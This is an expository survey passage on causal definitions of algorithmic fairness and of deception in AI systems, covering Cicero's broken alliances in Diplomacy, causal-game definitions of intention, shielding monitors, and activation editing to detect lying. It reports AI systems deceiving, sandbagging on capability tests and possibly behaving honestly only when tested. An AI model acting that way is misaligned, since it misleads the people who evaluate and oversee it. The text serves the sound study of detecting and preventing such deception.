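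- Measurement error corresponds to demographic parity. Each group has 100 people, of whom 50 commit a crime, and a program flags exactly those 50. The police record all the crimes in group 1 but only half of those in group 2.
- Selection on the label, or outcome, corresponds to equalized odds. A program reads lab results and flags 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in either group. The data contain 50 sick people from each group, but 50 healthy people from group 1, which is richer and gets more tests, and only 10 from group 2.
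- Selection on predictors corresponds to calibration. A bank lends to everyone with a strong financial record. In either group, 90% of people with strong records and 50% of people with weak ones would repay. The data contain 100 people with strong records from each group, but 100 with weak records from group 1 and only 20 from group 2.

In the next table, a positive outcome is a recorded crime, a disease or a repaid loan, and a positive prediction is a flag or an approval. Each cell gives the figure for group 1, then for group 2.

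| | Positive predictions | Among positive outcomes | Among negative outcomes | Positive outcomes among positive predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 33% | 100%, 50% |
| Disease | 50%, 70% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 95% |
| Loans | 50%, 83% | 64%, 90% | 17%, 50% | 90%, 90% |

All three programs are counterfactually fair because they use only information that A does not affect. Each satisfies one criterion and fails the other two. An auditor who demanded equalized odds from the crime program would penalise it for flagging 25 people whose crimes the police missed.

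The correspondence has two limits. The theorem does not cover cases where A affects the outcome, as when prejudiced employers cause members of one group to default more often. Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which excludes the coin examples, where the effects of A cancel out. Designed predictors often violate faithfulness, as Kilbertus and colleagues argued, and training a predictor to satisfy one of the criteria makes a violation more likely. Yet Anthis and Veitch hope that developers will use existing tools for enforcing statistical criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness.

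### Parity among people of equal ability

Generali Lince and colleagues connect causal and statistical criteria by changing what a counterfactual holds fixed. In their example, a student's coursework depends on gender, ability and luck, such as having a distracting neighbour. An ordinary counterfactual changes gender and keeps the student's ability and luck. Theirs also changes gender and keeps ability, but it draws luck again at random, which they call resampled noise. They assume that ability has the same distribution in every group and that we can recover it exactly from gender and coursework. Under these assumptions, their version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability.

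This condition is much easier to check, because it requires only the distribution of predictions among students with a given ability and gender, but it no longer concerns what would have happened to a particular student. Whether a program counts as fair also depends on where the analyst draws the line between ability and luck. If the coin stands for luck, a fresh toss gives everyone a 50% chance in either group, so the program that predicts X counts as fair under both equations for X. If the coin stands for ability, the program that reverses it for one group counts as unfair.

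Their experiments give some idea of how much the distinction matters in practice by comparing their method with one that enforces ordinary demographic parity and ignores ability. In a simulation, they made coursework marks rise with ability in one group and fall with it in the other. The ordinary method then matched the most able students in one group with the least able in the other, and left a quarter of the original unfairness among students of equal ability. On the law school data, with ability inferred from Kusner and colleagues' causal model, it left only 9%, and the two methods were about equally accurate.

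That would support Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, but when a neural network estimated ability instead, enforcing ordinary demographic parity made the unfairness almost 17 times as large. The network's estimates of ability probably still differed between black and white students, so giving both groups the same predictions overall meant giving different predictions to students with the same estimated ability.

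### Verdicts under different causal diagrams

*Counterfactual Fairness* and most of its successors take the causal diagram as given. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists the difficulty of defining that diagram as a common limitation of causal measures.

In the Berkeley case, the assumed causal diagram mattered more than the choice between causal definitions. Bhadane and colleagues compared definitions based on arrows in the diagram, interventions and counterfactuals. If nothing hidden affects both department choice and admission, all three test whether each department admits men and women at equal rates. If a hidden factor might affect both, all three lead to the much weaker inequality that the Berkeley data easily satisfy. Testing basic counterfactual fairness, which also forbids the route through department choice, would mean comparing overall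 admission rates again.

Under either diagram, failing the test is evidence of unfairness, but passing it does not establish fairness. Bhadane and colleagues construct a case where sex directly affects every decision, but an unobserved coin toss completely hides the effect.

Analysts who do not know the diagram sometimes use causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns of independence in the data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three such algorithms on the same American census records, with salary as the outcome. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes, including one through working hours. GES also found a direct arrow from sex, but no route from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden causes, could determine the direction of only one relevant route, from marital status to salary.

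An auditor who had run only GES would know just that one algorithm found no causal path from race to pay among the recorded variables, which do not include inherited wealth or discrimination by employers. The auditor might nevertheless report that race does not affect pay.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues test a program against many plausible diagrams instead of one. The analyst rules out certain arrows, and an algorithm generates diagrams that fit the rest of the data. In a simulation with two features, the researchers estimate how many refusals would become approvals if A changed from 0 to 1. These are the results for a simple classifier, with the range covering 95% of the diagrams.

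| What the analyst assumes | Refusals that would change | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21% | 0–60% |
| Neither feature affects A | 58% | 50–67% |
| A does not directly affect feature 1 | 0.4% | 0–7% |
| A does not directly affect feature 2 | 18% | 0–59% |

Ruling out a single arrow in the causal diagram changes a finding of severe discrimination to one of almost none, and the new finding looks just as certain. The range includes only diagrams that fit the analyst's assumption, so an error in that assumption would not show up in it.

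Sometimes an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute is enough to reach a clear causal conclusion. On the census records, Valério and colleagues at first found no clear discrimination and a lot of uncertainty. When they ruled out causal arrows from variables such as occupation to sex, they found with high confidence that the programs disadvantaged women. On the Florida COMPAS records, a similar restriction implied that between 28% and 39% of predictions that a black defendant would reoffend would have changed if the defendant had been white. However, Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. FCI allows for them, which may be why Zanna and colleagues could settle so little with it on the same census records.

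Leaving a real arrow out of a causal diagram seems to be a worse mistake than including a false one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a score of 0.430 on a measure of discrimination when the analyst used the correct diagram. The score fell to 0.012 when the analyst left out the direct arrow from A to the outcome, but barely changed, to 0.445, when the analyst added a false arrow. This favours keeping doubtful arrows, although allowing for more hidden causes leaves fewer effects that we can calculate from data.

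Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared an expert's causal diagram with one produced by the algorithm FCI, using the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% under the expert's diagram and +3.2% under FCI's, but the estimates under the expert's diagram were so noisy that this reversal means little. A clearer difference was that FCI's diagram kept only one mediator, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The expert's other mediators were merely associated with gender in FCI's diagram. The expert's diagram is not a reliable standard either, since it relies on one person's judgement and contains loops, which these methods do not allow.

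### What the causal model adds to a statistical check

The best argument for using a causal model, even if an auditor ends up comparing rates between groups anyway, is that it helps the auditor choose which rates to compare. The impossibility theorems left that choice open. The reason to choose demographic parity for the crime program and equalized odds for the disease program is a claim about how the records came about. People who know how the police or the hospital works can dispute that claim, but they would have little to investigate if the auditor simply preferred one error rate over another.

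Causal claims also matter in deciding what a disparity proves. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a case about the death penalty in Georgia, the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not sufficient evidence of discrimination. Anthis and Veitch point out that the Court wanted evidence that "racial considerations played a part". A comparison of rates cannot provide that evidence without some account of how the decisions were made.

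However, the model does not give individuals the guarantee that made counterfactual fairness attractive. A company that calls its program counterfactually fair claims that the program passes a statistical check and that, given how the world works, passing the check is enough to make the program counterfactually fair. Outsiders with the right records can verify the first claim. They can sometimes refute the second, as with the law school leftovers, but they can never confirm it.

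Rosenblatt and Witter's proof is most useful as a warning that a company can make any program that satisfies demographic parity count as counterfactually fair if it may choose its causal model after seeing the results. Silva observes that a critic with the same freedom can find a model that fits the data and makes the program count as unfair. Auditors should therefore settle on a set of plausible causal diagrams before they see the results, and report which ones would change the verdict.

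Zanna and colleagues propose a form for such reports, the Causal Card, which lists the assumptions behind each claim and labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. They have tried it only on the census example, and it can list only the assumptions people have thought of. But the card would make it harder to report "we found no route from race to pay" to a manager or regulator as "race does not affect pay."

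## Causal definitions of deception in AI systems

Two AI systems can give the same false answer equally often for different reasons. One may have learned a common mistake from its training data, while the other may give the answer because it gains when people believe it. Some definitions of deception ignore this difference, and others use structural causal models to capture it.

### Defining deception by its effects

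Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This functional definition depends on how a system's behaviour affects what others believe, not on what goes on inside the system.

One of Park and colleagues' main examples is Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta had tried to train Cicero to be largely honest. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that we can recognise this pattern as deceptive, and guard against it, without settling whether Cicero has beliefs or desires.

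Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, define deception functionally by three conditions: the listener's action benefits or could benefit the system, the action is reasonable given what the listener believes, and that belief conflicts with the system's own. They say this avoids attributing intentions to the system, though the third condition still assumes that it has beliefs.

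Critics think functional definitions are too coarse. Park and colleagues' examples of deception include language models that repeat popular misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. A model may repeat this claim only because people often write it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argues that most earlier work confuses errors of this kind with intentional deception.

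Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second whether it admits doing so. In a quarter of runs it trades and hides the fact, so anyone who reads only those transcripts would call it deceptive. But neither the trade nor what the listener will believe affects the second coin. Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but not for explaining why a system misled someone.

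Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer by counting a falsehood as deception only if it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the listener does. The coin program fails the first test. *DecepEval* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive. The additions increased deception across the nine models it evaluated. Such comparisons already go beyond counting falsehoods because they concern what the system would have done in other circumstances.

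### Belief and intention in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt gave a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They started from a standard view in philosophy that deception is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises it. To apply this view to a program, they had to define what it means for a program to believe or intend something.

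They used structural causal games, which add agents to a structural causal model. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that these games start from an influence diagram, which sorts variables into chance events, decisions and utilities. Utilities are what the decision-maker tries to maximise. A causal game has several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. A decision has no equation until an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what the agent observes. Once every agent has a policy, the game is an ordinary causal model and we can intervene on it.

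Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definitions, which refer only to behaviour.

- Belief: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.
- Intention: an agent intentionally causes an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, it would be just as happy with an alternative policy. The alternative is called the reference policy.
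- Deception: S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it.

The test for intention separates aims from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

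In symbols, let π be the agent's policy and π′ the reference policy. The agent intends an outcome if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with the outcome fixed at the value it has under π].

People often act for more than one reason, so the intended outcome may be one of several that we have to fix together. But the set must contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise we could fix the loss of the car along with the insurance payment, and the loss would count as intended too.

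### A weak defender that acts strong

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend its position or retreat. An attacker, T, sees this choice but not the defender's type, and decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

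Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. These are the defender's scores.

| Defender's policy | When strong | When weak | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the attacker were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The defender does best by always defending. The attacker's best response is not to attack, which is right 90% of the time. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

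Now take a game in which the defender is weak and defends anyway.

1. The attacker has a false belief. It holds back, as it would have if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. By the definition it believes that the defender is strong.
2. The defender intentionally causes the attacker's decision. With no attack guaranteed, the honest policy would score 3.0, which is more than the 2.9 from always defending. So the defender bluffs in order to prevent an attack.
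3. The defender does not believe that it is strong. It can see that it is weak, and it would defend whatever it saw, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong.

The weak defender therefore deceives the attacker. A strong defender following the same policy deceives nobody, because the attacker's belief about it is true.

Nine in ten defenders are strong, so an attacker that had seen nothing would also have held back. The bluff therefore does not change the attacker's mind. It only withholds what an honest retreat would have revealed. It counts as intentional because the reference policy is the honest one, though whether that is the right comparison is disputed.

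We can change the payoffs so that only the intention is missing. Suppose an attack doesn't lower the defender's score, and the defender scores 1 for defending whether it is strong or weak, because its supplies are inside the walls. It still defends when weak, it still knows that it is weak, and the attacker still wrongly takes it for strong. But even if we guarantee that no attack will come, the honest policy scores 0.9 on average, compared with 1 for always defending, so the defender has misled the attacker without intending to.

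The causal diagram of this variant shows why. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In this diagram, no arrow leads from the attacker's decision to the defender's utility. This suggests that deception could be prevented by removing such a path while training the agent.

### Training agents not to deceive

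Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) had already proposed a method of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that travel along approved causal paths. It uses the same path-specific effects as the fairness research, but the paths run from an action to a reward.

In a simple example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if pushing would leave the person on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

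The equivalent in the war game is to remove the arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's decision during training. The defender can then gain only by choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy. But in the second game Sahbane and colleagues tried, the agent learned nothing from this training.

In that game, S sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to T, who bets on what S saw. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but in a random 10% of rounds it gains more if T bets on the next number up. The best policy for S is to report honestly in 90% of rounds and mislead T in the rest, and T still does best by trusting every report. S can gain only by influencing T, so if training removes that influence, every policy is equally good for S and it has no reason to report honestly. T then has to guess, and is right a third of the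 time.

Sahbane and colleagues instead propose shielding, in which a monitor blocks unsafe policies. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it for the three conditions for deception in every possible situation, and the agent adopts the new policy only if it passes.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
| --- | --- | --- |
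| No safeguard | Deceives | Deceives |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, with the best honest score | Learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, with the best honest score | Honest, with the best honest score |

The result supports shielding only where the check is feasible. These games last one move and T's policy never changes, but Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every situation might be impossible in realistic problems. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from.

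Path-specific objectives avoid that check, but they remove the agent's incentive to influence someone without removing the influence itself. The defender with supplies inside its walls would still mislead the attacker after such training, because it never needed the attacker's mistake. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues found that in a simulated recommendation system, removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change but did not stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them.

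The recanting witness problem also returns when an agent acts over several steps. To avoid it, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a simulation, or assuming how the protected part of the world would develop if the agent did nothing unusual.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

The 2023 definition does not require S to say anything false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. They describe a game character that two of them designed to mislead the game's players, which were language models. In 95.8% of cases it did so by misdirection, using true statements and selective framing, rather than by making things up. A monitor that checked only for false statements would miss nearly all of this.

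The definition also covers indifference to the truth. Suppose a booking program tells every customer that the hotel has a pool, because customers who hear this are more likely to book. It would say this whether or not there was a pool, so by the behavioural test it does not believe there is one. If there is no pool, the program deceives the customers who book because of the claim. This seems right, since we would say the same of a human salesman.

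Starace and colleagues' own version for algorithms gives a different result because it requires that the algorithm would behave differently if the false proposition were true. On a literal reading, neither the booking program nor the weak defender is deceptive, since both act the same way whether the proposition is true or false.

The original definition is weak because it does not require S to have caused T's mistake. Suppose Tom wrongly thinks the shops are open. Sara knows they are closed, but she wants the house to herself, so she offers him a lift into town and he accepts. She intentionally caused his decision, he has a false belief that affects it, and she does not share that belief. All three conditions hold, although Sara has done nothing to suggest that the shops are open. Some people would call her silence deceptive, but exploiting someone's mistake is not obviously the same as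 causing it.

Failed attempts are not deception under the definition, because T must have a false belief. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a case where this matters. A human who can see an AI system's abilities is testing whether it reports them honestly. The system thinks the human is testing for dangerous abilities and cannot see them, so it pretends to be less capable than it is. The human notices and refuses to deploy it. Nobody holds a false belief about the system's abilities, so it has not deceived anyone, but a safety tester would care about the attempt.

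An ordinary causal game cannot represent this misunderstanding, because all the agents in it know which game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore give each agent its own model of the game, including a model of what the other agents believe. Their framework can then describe what the system was trying to do, even though it misunderstood the test.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models belief as a matter of degree. The listener assigns probabilities to different states of the world, and the speaker can state each fact truthfully, misstate it or leave it out. In the war game, the attacker would be 90% sure that the defender was strong, whereas under the 2023 definition it simply believes so. The drawback is that researchers have to specify how the listener updates its probabilities, while the behavioural definition requires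 only the listener's actions.

### Testing for intention

To apply the 2023 definition to a real system, we need to work out what the system intends without knowing its utility function. In their 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the utility-based definition if the system behaves optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

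Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was, and Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

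They also try the test on GPT-4 but don't report success rates. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended for him to get medical help.

The test gave a misleading result in another example. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

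The result also depends on what we count as the agent. A trained defender in the war game sees only its own strength. If we move it to a game where the attacker has no army, it will still defend when weak, because nothing it can see has changed. Under the test, it then did not intend to prevent an attack. But if we retrain it in the new game, it will learn to retreat when weak, and under the test it did intend to prevent an attack. Only the training process adapts in this example, so the training process passes the test for intention and the finished program does not.

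### Behaviour and mechanism

All these tests are causal, but they change an agent's surroundings and observe what it does without examining its internal states. A mechanistic definition requires particular internal states to cause the falsehood. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false.

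Shkolnikov shows that a language model's answer may not reflect its internal state. The model scores each possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Two open models read factual records, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and answered questions such as whether the log contained more than five. In most cases the random step could not have produced the false answer. Where it could, about one answer in five was false, and some of these false answers came from models that had scored the true answer higher. A transcript would show the false answers but not these scores.

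This is an objection to judging a model by a single answer. Repeated behavioural tests could detect this kind of randomness, because it would not depend on whether the model gained from the falsehood. The harder disagreement is about systems that pass every behavioural test.

A program could choose its moves from a huge table that lists what the bluffing defender would do in every possible version of the war game. It would behave exactly like the defender, so by the behavioural definitions it would deceive the attacker. But it would not count as deceptive on a mechanistic definition, because nothing in the program represents the attacker or weighs the risk of an attack.

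The disagreement follows an older one about belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the view, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. On this view, the table has beliefs if attributing them helps us predict its moves. Representationalists reply that a believer needs some internal structure that represents what it believes.

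In practice the two kinds of definition may agree more often than the table suggests. No real program could store an answer for every situation. Ward and colleagues also cite a result showing that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it behaves nearly optimally under many interventions. But the result depends on behaviour across a wide range of interventions, and testers can try only a few.

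A mechanistic definition would be most useful for a model that recognises tests and behaves honestly in all of them, because its internal states might reveal a plan that its answers did not. To show that such a state produces a falsehood, researchers would have to change the state by editing the model's activations and check whether the falsehood disappears. If the edit also changed the model's knowledge or goals, they could not tell which change had removed the falsehood.

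## Whether a model's beliefs and intentions can be changed one at a time

Suppose a language model reads an equipment log with seven warnings and tells a safety inspector that there were fewer than five. It may have miscounted, or it may have known the number and misled the inspector so that the machine would pass. To find out, we would like to change only what the model believes, or only what it is trying to achieve, and see whether its answer changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that nobody can change race by itself, because many of its supposed effects are part of what race is. It may be impossible to change a belief or an intention by itself for the same reason, even though a neural network is much easier to experiment on than a society.

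### Editing a model's activations

In some ways a neural network is ideal for causal research. Known equations produce each activation from earlier ones, and researchers can read every number, so no hidden common cause can bias their results. They can set an activation to any value without altering the equations for the others, so modularity holds for activations even if it fails for social categories. They can also run the model with and without an edit, keeping the prompt and random choices the same. This comparison was impossible for Maria, who could not sit the same exam both with and without the preparatory course.

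Activation patching, a common edit, copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it using an example about famous landmarks.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
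3. See whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the component alone. Let e and c be the component's activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and let v be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

c + (⟨e, v⟩ − ⟨c, v⟩) v,

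where ⟨e, v⟩ is the position of e along v.

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the formula as h + αv, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A researcher might use steering to try to make a model more honest.

1. Run the model on some prompts that ask for honest answers and others that ask for dishonest ones, and average the activations for each set.
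2. Subtract the dishonest average from the honest one to get v.
3. Give the model a new prompt, and add αv at the same layer each time it produces a piece of text.
4. Repeat with several values of α, including 0, and compare the answers.

Suppose that with α = 2 the model tells the inspector that there were seven warnings. The false answer then depended on something the vector changed, and we could not have learned this just by observing the model. But the vector may not have changed an intention. Prompts that ask for honesty may also make a model more careful, so steering may have corrected a miscount instead.

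To say that an activation represents an intention, researchers need a theory that connects the two. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes one, and Mossé and colleagues use the same general approach for race. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with variables such as the number of warnings and whether the model wants the machine to pass. They match each variable to some of the network's activations, then check whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of edits for which the network and the algorithm agree. If it is 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network does under every edit they tried.

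### Edits that work by an unusual route

Makelov and colleagues found that an edit can have exactly the predicted effect without changing anything the network normally uses. Their simplest example is a network with three internal units that copies its input. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

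| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row uses a direction that points equally towards the first two units. The two inputs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The network stores its input in the third unit, which still holds 1, but the output becomes 5, as we would expect if the input were stored along the patched direction. The patch works by giving the second unit a value it never has in an ordinary run.

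Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that such results are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the patch still works. They calculate that even the third unit fails this test, because the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and at that length the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, so the test cannot distinguish it from the third unit in such a small network.

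Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from a real language model. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. They found directions that seemed to store the order of the names, in a part of the model that earlier research considered unimportant for this task. But patching these directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much patching shifted the relative probabilities of the two names. They also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that passed further tests, so they do not reject patching altogether.

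Which side is right depends partly on the purpose of the edit. Any edit that works reliably will do for controlling a model's answers, but finding out why the model misled the inspector requires editing something that was active at the time.

Interventions other than patching can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a network that answers A if any of three units is active and B otherwise. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. They add the difference between the average A and average B activations to the activations for two B inputs, much as steering does. The network then answers A for both inputs, but for one of them only the third unit is active.

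The paper also describes edits whose side effects appear only in certain contexts. In a version of its example with a third possible answer, C, the edited network gives the expected answer in some contexts but answers C in others where the unedited network would not. A researcher who steered a model towards honesty could therefore see honest answers in every test and still have changed the model's behaviour in untested situations.

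Grant and colleagues found that three widely used editing methods all produced activations outside the usual range when tested on real networks. This is sometimes harmless, because some differences don't affect later layers. They also tried penalising edits that moved activations away from those that occur naturally. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They acknowledge that the edited model could still reach its output by an unusual route.

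*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) suggests why pushing a model's activations in a straight line so often takes them outside their usual range. Its experiments use questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the middle, where no day's activations lie. Steering along the curve instead moved the model's answers smoothly through the days in order.

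*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result for a model that predicts numbers from a distribution with a given average and spread. Steering the model in a straight line towards a new average also distorted the spread, so trying to change one part of its estimate changed another. Steering along the curve kept the predictions closer to the target.

Small edits may also fail even when they use the right direction. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), natural activations lie in separate regions, and later layers pull slightly disturbed activations back into them. On this account, steering works by pushing an activation from one region into another. If so, an edit strong enough to have any effect may replace the whole state instead of adjusting a single feature.

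An edit that doesn't change a model's behavior is therefore also hard to interpret. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which the leader of a secret team gains by lying about which team it is on. An automatic method had divided one model's activations into features and labeled each one. The researchers turned more than 100 features with labels related to deception up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The labels may have been wrong, or lying may not depend on any single feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they ran few trials.

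### One network, many explanations

Even if every edit kept a network in natural states, several explanations could fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network had just two layers of three units between input and output, so the researchers could search for explanations exhaustively.

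They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for units that responded to edits exactly as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. More experiments of the same kind could not have shown which algorithm the network "really" used, because both already predicted the results perfectly.

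Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so we do not know how many explanations would fit such a model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

One response is that we do not need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined, and this can be true even if several explanations fit equally well. But the choice between them can matter for deception. Suppose one explanation of the false report includes a variable for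 what the inspector will believe, while in another the model simply gives a low number in response to the word "inspector". If both fit the results of every edit, we cannot tell from the experiments whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

The choice becomes almost unlimited if researchers may match activations to variables however they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The most important assumption is that the activations in each layer still contain all the information in the input. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input, itself carry out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network, and write back activations that produce the required output.

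Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. On the task of naming who receives something, they used a flexible mapping to match an algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The proof does not guarantee that researchers can learn such a mapping from a limited number of examples, but this one also worked on examples held back for testing.

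With linear mappings, which can only rotate the space of activations, the match became nearly perfect only after the model was trained. The method therefore keeps some of its value if researchers use only linear mappings. But networks seem to store some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

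Rosenblatt and Witter's proof relied on a similar freedom to choose the causal model afterwards. Here, a researcher with unlimited freedom could match a deceptive algorithm to an AI model that only miscounts, if both give the same answers.

### Finding out what the model believes

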